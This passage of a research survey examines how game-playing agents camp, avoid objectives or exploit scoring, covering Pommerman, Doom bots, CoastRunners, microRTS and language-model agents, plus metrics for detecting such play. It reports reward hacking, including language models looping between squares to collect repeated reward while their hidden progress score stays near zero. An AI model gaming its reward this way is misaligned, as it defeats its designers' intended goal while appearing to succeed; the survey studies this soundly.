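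Resnick and colleagues warned that agents can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, in which they avoid blowing themselves up by never using bombs. Placing bombs is strongly correlated with losing, yet an agent has to use them well to win. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2018) ran into this problem in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL*. They tried two algorithms of the family that Arnold used, one of them with memory, and the only sensible behaviour either learned was a "coward" strategy of not placing bombs.

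Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how dangerous bombs are to a beginner by counting every path an agent could follow after placing one on a typical starting board. If the agent acted at random until the explosion, its chance of killing itself was between 38% and 46%, depending on the corner. On an empty board, the best case, it was still 16%. In the worst case, a long corridor with wood on both sides, only one of the 5⁹ (about two million) possible action sequences led to safety.

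The risk compounds with each bomb. If one bomb kills its owner with probability x, then k bombs do so with probability

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

An agent may well need eight bombs to dig its way to an opponent. If each bomb has a 40% chance of killing the agent, it has a 1.7% chance of surviving all eight. Even then it has not won, because its opponents are still alive. Not bombing avoids this large risk of an early loss and often leads to a draw.

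Discounting can make passivity worse. Gao and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. At that rate, a death ten steps after placing a bomb keeps 35% of its weight, but a win 100 steps away keeps less than 0.003%. They added smaller rewards along the way, such as 0.5 for killing an opponent and 0.01 for destroying wood, so their agents didn't depend entirely on the distant win.

An opponent's mistake can also lead to a reward for passivity. Kartal and colleagues point out that the learning agent receives a full win when an opponent blows itself up, even if the agent was camping, but a full loss when it blows itself up while trying to attack. In team games, teammates share the result. Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2019) note in *Skynet*, which describes their Pommerman competition entry, that one agent can kill both opponents while its partner camps, and both then earn the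 reward.

### Making early attempts safer

The remedy in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* was to stop the agent from taking actions that would certainly kill it. Before each move, a small program calculated how many steps the agent would need to reach safety after each possible action. If a bomb would explode first, the program removed that action. The agent then learned by trial and error among the remaining actions.

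Gao and colleagues tested this against opponents that never moved, so the agent only had to dig towards them, bomb them and escape. The agent learned the task with the filter, but without it, the agent trained for five days and played 400,000 games without a win. The researchers had also added a small reward for moving to squares the agent hadn't visited recently, to discourage camping, but this evidently wasn't enough on its own.

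The filtered agent, which had never trained against an opponent that moved, then played against SimpleAgent, a rule-based program that comes with the game. Against three copies of SimpleAgent, it won 43, 40 and 42 games in three sets of 100. An equally strong player should win about 25, or closer to 20 by Resnick and colleagues' measurements, because many games end in draws. In team games, the agent won 69, 65 and 76 out of 100.

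Kartal and colleagues tried demonstrations instead. Several copies of an agent played a smaller two-player version of the game in parallel and trained one shared network. In one copy, a search program chose the moves by simulating possible continuations, and the network learned to imitate it. The search program blew itself up less often than an agent just starting to learn, so its games gave the network more examples of bombs used safely. The researchers also trained the network to predict how close each game was to its end, which gave it something to learn from at every step. Both additions sped up learning against the rule-based opponent, and they worked best together.

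The filter result is good evidence that these agents were passive because of how they learned. The reward for winning stayed the same, and removing the fatal mistakes was enough to let the agents learn to use bombs. However, the filter depends on knowing exactly when and where every bomb will explode, and a Doom agent that sees only the screen has no comparable way to identify fatal actions.

### Avoidance in recent agents

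Trained agents still end up avoiding each other. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) trained a squad of five computer-controlled fighters against a scripted bot. The squad earned a small reward at each step for being near the bot. In one version of the training, the squad also received one of four tactics at random and earned a bonus for following it. The bonus for retreating grew with distance.

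Nair and Karim meant to reward retreating as one tactic among several, but at its original size, the retreat bonus could cancel the reward for being close. When the squad had orders to retreat and the bot was also scripted to keep away, both sides backed off without fighting, and the squad received the same bonus as it would have for retreating from a fight. Training collapsed after about 1.6 million steps. Nair and Karim then halved the bonus and stopped assigning the retreat tactic against bots that might themselves retreat.

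Language models can play passively even without training on the game. In *Playing DOOM with 1.3M Parameters*, Golchinfar, Vaziri and Marquardt (2026) tested four of them in a Doom arena where enemies approach from every side. Each model received the view as a grid of text characters, along with a grid of distances. GPT-4o-mini, by then an old and small model, made no kills in ten episodes. It survived for 104 decisions on average, compared with 81 to 88 for the other three, and more than 60% of its actions were turns.

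Golchinfar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini fell back on self-preservation because the prompt gave it no objective. That can't be the whole explanation, since the other three models had the same prompt and made 13 kills between them. The models also had no memory of earlier frames, and GPT-4o-mini took about two-thirds of a second to answer. Turning on the spot while surrounded could as easily have been a slow, confused search for a target as an attempt to hide. It was also a poor way to survive. A tiny specialised model, trained on about two hours of human play, made 178 kills in ten episodes and lasted 388 decisions on average.

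Instructions can change how passive a language model is. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had language models play Diplomacy, a board game of conquest and negotiation in which each unit can move, support another unit or hold its position. Initially, 58.9% of the orders from Mistral-Small, a small open model, were to hold. The researchers rewrote the prompt three times, each time urging more aggression, and the share fell to 24.1%. With the final prompt, another small model, Devstral-Small, won nine games out of ten, up from three. That prompt also gave more examples of how to support an attack, so the added aggression may not account for all of the improvement.

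Wording can also make a language model less aggressive. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o's attack rate in a survival simulation fell from 83.3% to 16.7% when the researchers added one sentence telling it that it was a player in a simulation game. The paper interprets the original aggression as a possible survival instinct. A more modest reading is that the model's willingness to attack depends heavily on how the prompt describes the situation. Under either reading, a measurement of a language model's passivity applies only to the prompt used.

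### Whether camping is a fault

On one view, an agent that camps in a corner is playing correctly if waiting there earns the highest available score, and designers who dislike the result should change the scoring.

Caution can be correct. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a drone that learned to race against another. Against a working opponent, it reached 9.9 metres a second and averaged 5.9. After the opponent crashed, it slowed to a maximum of 8.7 and an average of 5.3. Its remaining rewards were then safe as long as it finished the course, so extra speed would only have added risk. Holding a position can also be part of strong play. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, 2018) reports that agents playing Capture the Flag learned to defend, navigate and follow teammates,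 and won more often than strong human players.

The opposing view is that camping works only because the opponents are weak. Gao and colleagues found that a Pommerman agent can learn to beat SimpleAgent without placing a bomb. It stands diagonally next to SimpleAgent and blocks its escape, so SimpleAgent dies on its own bomb. This counts as a win, but the researchers report that the trick doesn't carry over to other types of opponent.

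The competition agent therefore trained first against opponents that never moved, then against opponents that moved safely but never placed bombs. Neither kind of opponent could blow itself up, so the agent could win only by attacking. It won about 70% of its games against the first group but never reached 20% against the second, and nearly all the other games ended in draws. It still placed second among the learning agents in a 2018 competition.

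Both views can be right about the same agent. Camping may be the best available strategy against weak opponents but a poor one against strong opponents. If so, scoring the agent only against weak opponents will favour camping. Two experiments would help to show why an agent camps.

One way to check whether camping is the best play under a given reward is to train a second agent with the same reward and opponents, but with help early in training, such as a filter or demonstrations. If the second agent plays actively and earns more reward, camping was not the best play, and the first agent had failed to learn something better. This happened in Pommerman against motionless opponents, where the agent that learned to bomb won games that the unaided agent never won.

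If the camper earns at least as much as the active agent, both should next play stronger opponents that neither has met, including some trained specifically to beat the camper. Both agents will probably score lower, so the test is whether the camper's score falls further. In Pommerman, the competition agent won about 70% of its games against a SimpleAgent team but only about 10% against a team that placed bombs only when they were certain to kill. That drop alone is weak evidence about camping, because no second agent with a different style played the same opponents. If the camper keeps its lead even against opponents trained to beat it, the designers' disagreement is with how the game is scored.

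Nobody appears to have run this comparison for Arnold. The single networks that camped did not play in the 2016 tournament. The version that competed had a very high kill-to-death ratio, but it already had a separate navigation network.

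## High scores from play that neglects the objective

An active agent can also neglect the objective. It may seek out fights and win most of them but still lose the game, because the reward it learned to increase mostly measures something other than winning. In a 2026 shooter study from Electronic Arts, the agent with the best kill-death ratio won the fewest games.

### Winning fights and losing games

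The game built for *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* was a two-against-two version of King of the Hill, in which teams compete to occupy a marked zone. The first team to spend a total of eight seconds in the zone won. Dead players came back, but each death halved the time their team had built up. If neither team had won after 60 seconds, the game was a draw.

Three kinds of agent took part:

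- The behaviour tree followed hand-written rules in a fixed order of priority. It retreated if badly hurt, then held or defended the zone if it was there or nearby, then attacked any visible enemy, and otherwise headed for the zone. Its two players shared information, so that one held the zone while the other guarded it.
- The language-model team had four learned policies, for reaching the zone, fighting, holding the zone and retreating to heal. About twice a second, the open model Gemma 3 27B read a summary of the game and chose a policy for each player.
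- The end-to-end agent used one network, trained with one reward function, for the whole game. It trained for 15 million steps in self-play and another 15 million against a simple scripted team.

Each pair of agent types played 1,000 games. Human teams also played 90 games against each type.

| Agent | K/D | Wins against end-to-end | Wins against language model | Wins against behaviour tree | Wins against humans |
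|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 2.07 | – | 19.2% | 16.8% | 1.1% |
| Language model | 0.90 | 67.0% | – | 46.4% | 25.6% |
| Behaviour tree | 0.41 | 72.2% | 51.5% | – | 13.3% |

In games against the other agents, the ranking by K/D is the reverse of the ranking by wins. The end-to-end agent won 18% of its 2,000 games, the language-model team 57% and the behaviour tree 62%. K/D is therefore hackable here in Skalse and colleagues' sense, since it ranks a worse agent above a better one. The gap between the behaviour tree and the language-model team was not statistically significant, but both won far more often than the end-to-end agent.

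The end-to-end agent fought actively, firing a median of 87 shots a game, compared with 81 for the language-model team and 26 for the behaviour tree. It also dealt the most damage, 240 points, and took the least, 130. Its games against the other two ended in draws 11.0% and 13.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for games between those two. It seems to have often stopped opponents from completing their eight seconds but failed to complete its own.

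Several of the 15 participants in the user study also described the end-to-end agent as shooting from a distance before going near the zone, and one said that "almost never being on objective" made it seem less human. Another called it "very passive" because it left the zone alone once the humans were there. The participants rated it as challenging as the language-model team, although it won only one of its 90 games against humans and the language-model team won 23.

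The behaviour tree could win with a poor K/D because deaths set a team back less than it might seem. A death reduces a team's time in the zone from six seconds to three, for example, but takes nothing from a team with no time there, and no single death can take away more than four seconds. A team that keeps returning to the zone can therefore die many times and still win. For a team that stays outside, the only direct benefit of a kill is that it sets the opponents back.

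### Did the reward overpay combat?

The researchers take the end-to-end agent's high K/D and low win rate as a sign of how important coordination was in their game. Another possible explanation is that the reward function made fighting too valuable. The end-to-end agent's main rewards are shown below, alongside those for the language-model team's zone-holding policy.

| Event | End-to-end agent | Zone-holding policy |
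|---|---|---|
| Killing an enemy | +3 | +3 |
| Dealing one point of damage | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Taking one point of damage | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Each step in the zone | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| Collecting a health pickup | +1.5 | 0 |
| Team wins | +10 | 0 |
| Team loses | −1 | 0 |

The end-to-end agent also received small rewards for approaching the zone and facing enemies, and small penalties for shooting, jumping and letting time pass.

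If each player has 100 health points, killing an enemy at full health earns 8 points, 3 for the kill and 5 for the damage. The agent made 12.5 decisions a second, so eight seconds in the zone take 100 decisions. If each decision counts as one step, those decisions earn 2 points, and winning adds 10. Two kills would therefore earn 16 points, compared with 12 for holding the zone and winning. Enemies also return after dying, so the agent can keep earning points from kills, while a win ends the game and any chance to earn more.

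Discounting makes a win even less attractive. The discount factor was 0.99 per decision, so a reward eight seconds away keeps only 37% of its value. For an agent that has just entered an empty zone, the win is worth about 3.7 points and the time in the zone about 1.3, for a total of about 5. A kill completed three seconds from now is worth about 5.5, so the reward favours fighting first when an enemy is in sight.

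Fighting first can be good play, and the language model's instructions recommended clearing threats before entering the zone. But the kill reward alone doesn't explain why an agent would stay outside an empty zone, since entering would still earn some reward and waiting would earn none.

The penalty for taking damage may explain more. The end-to-end agent earns 0.25 points a second for being in the zone, but losing five health points a second cancels this out. The zone-holding policy can lose 25 health points a second before the penalty cancels its zone reward, because it earns more for each step and loses less for each point of damage. Long-range shooting suits the end-to-end agent's rewards because it earns combat points while limiting damage.

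Applying the training rewards to the agent's median results gives a rough idea of where its points came from. It gained 12 points a game from the damage it dealt and lost about 7.4 for the damage it took and the shots it fired, leaving 4.6 before counting kills. At its win and loss rates, match results were worth only about 1.1 points a game. These results come from test games, though, and the agent may have won more often against the scripted team it trained with.

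The size of the zone reward is also uncertain. The game simulation updated 50 times a second, four times for every decision. If the agent received the zone reward at every update, eight seconds in the zone would earn 8 points, the same as killing an enemy at full health, instead of 2. Combat would then be less over-rewarded, although the agent could still keep earning points from kills, whereas a win would end the game.

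Coordination could also account for some of the result. Each end-to-end agent received its teammate's distance and direction, but not whether the teammate was hurt. The behaviour tree and the language model could use information about both teammates to divide the work. Human players disagreed about how well the end-to-end agents worked together. One saw no coordination, while another said they moved as a unit and focused their fire on one person.

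The same players gave the behaviour tree the lowest rating for coordination, yet it beat the end-to-end agent by 72.2% to 16.8%. Ratings from 15 people are weak evidence of how coordinated the agents were. But one player is enough to hold the zone, so poor teamwork doesn't fully explain why an agent would avoid it.

The reward may have caused poor coordination. Both teammates receive 10 points for a win, even if only one enters the zone and takes the enemy's fire. Assuming one step per decision, the player in the zone earns at most 2 extra points for the full eight seconds. It loses them all after taking 40 points of damage. Each player is therefore better off if its teammate takes the risk.

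The agent also lacked information that no change to the reward could supply. Its observations included the time remaining but not either team's progress, so it couldn't tell whether its opponents needed one more second to win or all eight. The summary given to the language model did include its team's progress. The end-to-end agent trained against a scripted team that walked to the zone and shot visible enemies but never retreated to heal, so shooting from a distance may have worked better in training than against the agents in the tests.

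Two further training runs could help distinguish these explanations. One would keep the reward function but give each player more information about its teammate and the score. The other would keep the observations but reduce the rewards for kills and damage. If the agent enters the zone and wins more often only in the second run, excessive combat rewards are the likely cause. On the existing evidence, the reward explains the long-range fighting better than poor coordination does, but it probably wasn't the only cause of the losses.

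### CoastRunners and rewards that return

In a well-known case, an agent scored well while neglecting the objective of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish quickly and ahead of their rivals, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the agent, which was trained to raise this score. The researchers had assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race.

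The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the course. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and went the wrong way around the course. It still scored 20% higher than human players on average, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding items along a route can seem sensible until the items reappear. Suppose each target is worth one point, a two-minute course has 60 targets, and a lagoon has three targets that return every five seconds. Circling the lagoon for two minutes earns 72 points, 20% more than finishing the course. With only two targets in the lagoon, circling earns 48 points and finishing becomes the better choice. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a designer has to examine the layout too.

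DeepMind (2020) describes the target points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling, which can happen when a shaping reward is not potential-based. In 2016, OpenAI suggested having agents imitate human players, letting people judge the agents' behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games.

StarCraft II agents found a similar loop in combat. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers rewarded a team of agents for damaging enemies' health or shields, intending them to defeat the enemy quickly. Some enemies' shields recharge, so the agents held back from killing them, waited for the shields to recover and then attacked again. The King of the Hill agent was rewarded for damage in much the same way, but the StarCraft agents could keep earning rewards from the same enemy.

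Language models have since reproduced the boat's behaviour in a much simpler game. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested them on Boat Race, a small grid where an agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. A separate score, hidden from the agent, measures progress around the track. In one game, GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth between two squares, collecting the same reward repeatedly.

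Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. These models reached a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that completed laps without this training, had a visible reward of 24.07 and a hidden score of 48.42. The visible reward was nearly the same for driving around the track as for stepping back and forth. The prompts did not mention laps, but this omission was only part of the problem. When the researchers told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still less than half of the Thinking model's.

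### Building an army without winning

An agent can also do useful things and still fail to win. Huang and Ontañón (2020) studied this problem in *Action Guidance* using microRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, put up buildings and train units to defeat an opponent. Researchers still use the game as a testbed, including in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

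The hardest of their three tasks was to defeat an opponent that chose its moves at random, though with a preference for attacking and gathering. The true reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Because an untrained agent rarely wins, the researchers also tried a shaped reward with these payments:

| Event | Shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Producing a combat unit | +7 |
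| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Harvesting a resource | +1 |
| Returning a resource to base | +1 |
| Issuing a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

The agent earned more for producing a single combat unit, or for gathering and returning three resources, than for winning. It also earned a small amount for moving a unit closer to the enemy base. Winning ended the game, so the agent could earn nothing more.

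Across ten training runs, agents trained on the shaped reward averaged only 0.08 on the true reward. If they never lost, that would mean eight wins and 92 draws per 100 games. In one typical game, the agent had workers, barracks and combat units and was attacking the enemy, but had not won by time step 6,000. An agent trained with the proposed alternative method was about to win at time step 440.

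The action guidance method trains two agents together. A helper learns from the shaped reward, while the main agent learns only from match results. At first, the helper chooses 95% of the actions, which gives the main agent a better chance of experiencing a win. The helper's share then falls, to zero in most versions, and the main agent chooses more of the actions itself.

The best version of action guidance averaged 0.52, compared with 0.08 for the shaped reward and −0.07 for learning from match results alone. However, its results varied widely between runs, and its average fell to 0.11 without an extra step that skipped updates from batches of play containing no reward.

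In another task, agents had to produce as many combat units as possible. Agents rewarded only for those units produced almost none. Agents also rewarded for gathering resources and constructing buildings averaged 9.57, so shaping helped them learn.

Agents trained with the shaped reward gathered all the available resources before they began producing combat units. One had three units at time step 1,410, while an agent trained with action guidance had three by time step 890. Agents trained with that version of action guidance averaged 9.48 units, almost the same as those trained with the shaped reward. The final count therefore did not reflect a delay that could have been fatal against an opponent that attacked early.

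### Recent language-model cases

A language model can score in a competitive game without doing what observers expect the score to measure. In *ROAR*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models play a shooter in which four players compete to be the last survivor. The score combines opponents defeated with survival time. Claude Haiku 4.5's shooting accuracy rounded to zero, yet it scored between 0.18 and 0.21 out of 1, so nearly all of its score must have come from surviving. On a cooperative level where points came from collecting coins and hunting chickens, it scored zero in real time. Survival was the stated objective of the competitive level, so this isn't a clear case of reward hacking, but the score is weak evidence of how well the model fights.

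Opponents' mistakes can inflate a score too. *MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition that drew 944 language-model agents from 76 teams. In Secret Mafia, one of its games, six players with hidden roles talk, vote and try to eliminate the other side. Just over half of the 882 final-stage games contained an error, usually an invalid move. The organisers concluded that the rankings could reflect an agent's ability to outlast opponents' errors as much as its skill at deception and deduction. Pommerman agents benefited similarly when opponents blew themselves up.

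Agents judged by match results against competent opponents have less room to score well while neglecting the objective. In *TextCraft*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 language models by their results in a real-time strategy game. They audited all 270 games played by the top three models, ran automated checks on all 900 games in the tournament, and found no rule violations and no wins that relied on unintended behaviour in the game software.

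The models could still neglect winning. In two-against-two games, the strongest team did worse when its members could chat, because they agreed to save for an expansion while their armies fell behind. When the researchers removed that agreement from the conversation and replayed the game three times, the team kept producing units, attacked together and won every time. Three replays are a small sample, but they suggest that a team can put its economy ahead of winning even when no reward encourages it to.

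## Companion measures and what they detect

A companion measure is a statistic that researchers report beside the main score to show how an agent obtained it. Because camping can raise K/D, Lample and Chaplot also reported Arnold's kills, deaths, suicides and items collected. They used the kill count to check that Arnold was exploring the map and finding enemies. A high suicide count is a sign of careless shooting.

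Kill count was an unreliable check on exploration. On a small, crowded map that Arnold knew from training, Arnold made more kills without its navigation network, though it collected far fewer items. Item count better reflected how much Arnold moved around, but it wasn't independent evidence that Arnold played well. The navigation network was rewarded for picking up items during training, so a higher count mainly showed that the training had worked.

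### What each measure can catch

Every companion measure has its own weakness. The table lists eight measures, with the kind of play each can reveal and an easy way for an agent to exploit the measure.

| Measure | What it can reveal | A cheap way to do well on it |
|---|---|---|
| Kills per minute | A high K/D that comes from very few fights | Attack constantly and accept many deaths |
| Items collected | Staying in one area, or neglecting health and ammunition | Circle a spot where items reappear |
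| Movement speed | Standing still | Run in small circles |
| Map coverage | Moving fast without going anywhere new | Tour the map while avoiding opponents |
| Shooting precision | Firing at random | Fire only at very close targets |
| Detection precision | Firing at walls and empty space | Hold fire until an opponent appears, then miss |
| Damage taken | Careless fighting that health packs make up for | Avoid all contact |
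| Objective time | Winning fights while neglecting the objective | Stand in the objective when nobody contests it |

Most of these shortcuts would show up in another row. An agent that fires only at point-blank range has good shooting precision but few kills, and one that tours the map avoiding everyone has good coverage but no kills. Measures are therefore most useful in pairs where a shortcut that raises one lowers the other. Kills per minute and K/D make a good pair because dividing the first by the second gives deaths per minute, so together they show how much an agent fought and how often it died.

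Objective time matters in games where kills are only a means of winning. The end-to-end agent in the King of the Hill study had the best K/D and the fewest wins, and human players sometimes show the same pattern. A PC Gamer article on *Call of Duty* describes a player who topped the scoreboard with 42 kills but ignored the zones his team had to hold, and his team nearly lost. In another match, a player scored 10,955 points without spending any time in the zone. These are a journalist's anecdotes, but a scoreboard column for time in the zone would have made both cases visible.

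A companion measure stays informative only while nobody is trying to raise it. If designers add it to the training reward, or write a rule that improves it directly, it becomes another proxy. This happened with movement speed in the 2017 Doom tournament.

### How the bots of 2017 played

For the 2017 tournament, the organisers extended the game engine to record how the bots played as well as how they scored. Wydmuch and colleagues report each bot's average speed, converted to kilometres an hour, along with its attacks, the hits and damage it took and the items it picked up. They also give two measures of shooting:

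shooting precision = attacks that damaged an opponent / all attacks

detection precision = attacks made with another player in view / all attacks

Each track consisted of ten 10-minute matches. The table shows five of the nine bots in Track 1, with K/D and total items calculated from the published figures.

| Place | Bot | Frags | Frags per death | K/D | Speed (km/h) | Attacks | Shooting precision | Detection precision | Items |
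|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marvin | 248 | 1.16 | 1.48 | 37.7 | 1,654 | 23.5% | 51.6% | 790 |
| 2 | Arnold2 | 245 | 0.84 | 1.08 | 40.5 | 1,148 | 32.8% | 64.3% | 490 |
| 5 | F1 | 164 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 25.3 | 587 | 29.5% | 49.8% | 246 |
| 6 | YanShi | 158 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 9.7 | 1,404 | 22.6% | 41.3% | 75 |
| 7 | DoomNet | 139 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 42.9 | 690 | 29.7% | 63.8% | 1,093 |

F1 and YanShi had almost the same frags and frags per death, but they played very differently. YanShi moved at less than half of F1's speed, picked up less than a third as many items and attacked more than twice as often. It made 246 kills to F1's 179, but it also killed itself 88 times to F1's 15, so the extra suicides cancelled out the extra kills in the frag count. K/D separates the two bots, at 0.62 for F1 and 0.90 for YanShi, because when a bot's K/D is below 1, a suicide lowers it by less than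 a kill raises it.

YanShi's low speed and small item count suggest that it stayed in a few places, but they don't prove that it was camping. A bot that crept around the whole map would have had the same average speed. YanShi also made about 820 attacks with no other player in view, which would be unexpected for a bot lying in wait. In Track 2, where its developers used different code, it moved at 25.7 km/h and had the best detection precision of any bot, at 76.4%.

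A high speed is just as hard to interpret. DoomNet was the fastest bot in Track 1 and picked up the most items, mostly ammunition, yet it finished seventh. Marvin, the winner, collected fewer items but far more medical kits and armour, which helped it stay alive. An item count is therefore more informative when researchers break it down by type.

Arnold2 and its Track 2 counterpart, Arnold4, no longer had a separate navigation network, so their developers hard-coded them to run straight ahead after standing still for about a second. This rule raises average speed whether or not the bot explores. An agent could run at 40 km/h around a circle ten metres across and never see the rest of the map. Arnold2's average speed of 40.5 km/h means that it rarely stood still, but finding out where it went would require a record of its positions.

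Damage taken added little information beyond the death count. All nine bots in Track 1 took between 152 and 162 health points of damage per death, so the two totals were nearly proportional. Hits taken were more informative. Marvin took 1,266 hits, almost twice as many as any other bot, but had the fewest deaths and took the least damage. It lost an average of 27 health points per hit, compared with 69 for Arnold2, possibly because armour absorbed part of the damage.

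Kills per minute depends on whether time spent dead is counted. Marvin made 315 kills and Arnold2 made 314 in the same 100 minutes, but dead bots had to wait ten seconds before returning. Marvin died 213 times and spent about 35 minutes waiting, while Arnold2 spent about 48. Arnold2 made 6.1 kills per minute alive and Marvin made 4.9, so Marvin matched Arnold2's total by staying alive longer.

### Waiting or stuck

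In Track 2, the bots played two matches on each of five maps they had never seen. Some failures are visible in the results for individual maps but not in the totals.

| Bot and map | Speed (km/h) | Attacks | Shooting precision | Detection precision | Kills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBoy, map 4 | 2.5 | 1,618 | 8.2% | 36.5% | 13 | 49 |
| TBoy, map 5 | 15.3 | 197 | 49.7% | 53.1% | 58 | 47 |
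| Turmio, map 1 | 4.7 | 873 | 2.1% | 8.0% | 12 | 46 |
| Turmio, map 5 | 9.9 | 187 | 45.5% | 43.6% | 50 | 44 |
| Arnold4, map 4 | 30.0 | 660 | 36.5% | 58.3% | 84 | 44 |

TBoy barely moved on map 4. It made 1,618 attacks in 20 minutes, about 1,030 of them when no other player was in view. Only 8.2% of its attacks did damage, and it got 13 kills. Its average speed over all five maps was 13.3 km/h, which looks slow but doesn't suggest a malfunction.

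TBoy was probably not camping on map 4, although its speed alone might suggest it. A successful camper should fire mainly when an opponent walks into view and die less often than a bot that wanders around. TBoy's detection precision was lower on map 4 than on any other map, and it died about as often as elsewhere. Turmio was even more extreme on map 1, making 92% of its attacks at nothing visible. Wydmuch and colleagues observed that certain wall textures made some bots "fire madly at walls". They don't name the bots, but TBoy and Turmio fit the description. Bots that fail this way need better vision rather than the incentive to move that would discourage camping.

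The number of attacks is not a reliable warning sign by itself. Five of the seven bots, including the accurate Arnold4, attacked most often on map 4, perhaps because it offered a faster weapon. Item counts can also mislead. No bot picked up a medical kit or any armour on map 4, probably because there were none to find, so a count of zero there can't be used to judge how well a bot explored.

Detection precision also needs a point of comparison. If a bot fires constantly without looking, the share of its attacks made with an opponent in view will equal the share of time that opponents are on its screen, which could be a third or more on a crowded map. Human players are usually close to 100%, according to Wydmuch and colleagues, because they don't fire when they see nobody. A shot can also damage an opponent who is out of sight, for example through a rocket's blast. On map 5, Turmio damaged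 opponents with a larger share of its attacks than it made with anyone in view.

### How much of a difference is chance

Arnold4 won Track 2 by 275 frags to YanShi's 273. Both bots made 275 kills, and YanShi's two suicides decided the result. If kills and suicides happen independently at random, the variance of a frag count is roughly the number of kills plus the number of suicides. The standard error of the difference between the two bots, meaning the typical size of its random error, is then

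√(275 + 0 + 275 + 2) ≈ 23

A lead of two frags is less than a tenth of that standard error. In Track 1 of the 2016 tournament, Arnold finished ahead of third-placed Clyde by 413 frags to 393, but the same calculation gives a standard error of about 35 for the gap between them. The organisers doubted that a repeat would produce the same order.

Even this understates the uncertainty in 2017, because the two bots did well on different maps. Arnold4's lead over YanShi on the five maps was −20, −17, −5, +28 and +16 frags. YanShi outscored Arnold4 on three maps, and would have won by 217 to 191 without map 4. If the maps are treated as a random sample of those the organisers might have chosen, the standard error of the total lead is about 47 frags.

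YanShi's better survival is more convincing. It died 186 times to Arnold4's 220, with fewer deaths on every map. The gap of 34 deaths has a standard error of about 11, calculated from the five maps in the same way. The tournament therefore gives fairly good evidence that YanShi was harder to kill, but almost none about which bot would score more frags on other maps.

Companion measures are often calculated from more events than the scores they accompany. TBoy's shooting precision on map 4 was 8.2% over 1,618 attacks, which would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points if the attacks were independent. The true error is larger because consecutive shots at the same wall are not independent, but it can't explain the gap between TBoy's precision and Arnold4's 36.5%.

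*Appendix*, in the documentation for the team shooter ET: Legacy, argues for rating players only by match results, because a rating based on kills favours a player who shoots 20 easy targets over one who avoids fights and captures the objective, and because players can't "farm" a rating based on results. But each match gives only one result. For two evenly matched teams, the standard error of a win rate is about 16 percentage points after ten games and 5 after 100. Wins are the better measure of what matters in such a game, but researchers who can run only a few matches will learn more about an agent's style from its kills, movements and shots.

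### Comparing an agent with human players

In *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) trained an agent to play the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive from the screen image. They used behavioural cloning, in which an agent learns to copy recorded actions, first on 95 hours of play from public servers and then on about three hours from a single strong player. The agent also learned to predict a reward that added points for kills and subtracted them for deaths and shots, but it didn't use this prediction to choose its actions.

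The researchers reported both numbers because they thought a strong player should do well on both. They tested the agent in deathmatch against easy and medium built-in bots and against human players.

| Player | Kills per minute, easy | K/D, easy | Kills per minute, medium | K/D, medium | Kills per minute, humans | K/D, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 5.06 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 2.09 | 1.43 | 0.59 |
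| Non-gamer | 4.25 | 1.80 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Casual gamer | 4.20 | 4.20 | 3.51 | 2.48 | 1.64 | 0.64 |
| Strong player | 14.00 | 11.67 | 7.80 | 4.33 | 4.27 | 2.34 |

On the easy setting, the agent made more kills per minute than the casual gamer but had a lower K/D. It fought more but also died more often, about 1.3 times a minute compared with once a minute for the casual gamer. The non-gamer's results are an even stronger reason to report both metrics, because that person made slightly more kills per minute than the casual gamer but died more than twice as often.

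These comparisons are uncertain because the human samples are small. The agent's results average eight ten-minute sessions, while each human result comes from a single ten minutes of play, because longer sessions tired the players. The casual gamer's figures on the easy setting correspond to 42 kills and ten deaths. One more death would have lowered the ratio to 3.82, below the agent's 3.87. Pearce and Zhu's conclusion that the agent roughly matched a casual gamer is a fair reading of the table, but the casual gamer could easily have had the lower K/D.

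Pearce and Zhu also wanted the agent to move like a human player, which neither number measures. They recorded the agent's position during 100 minutes of play on the medium setting, divided the map into a 60 × 60 grid and worked out the share of time it spent in each square. They compared this distribution with those of the human recordings and the built-in bot.

The comparison uses the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a set of piles of earth, the distance is the least work needed to turn one set into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it travels:

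EMD(P, Q) = min Σ fᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here fᵢⱼ is the share of time moved from square i to square j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. The amounts leaving each square must add up to its share in P, and the amounts arriving at each square must add up to its share in Q.

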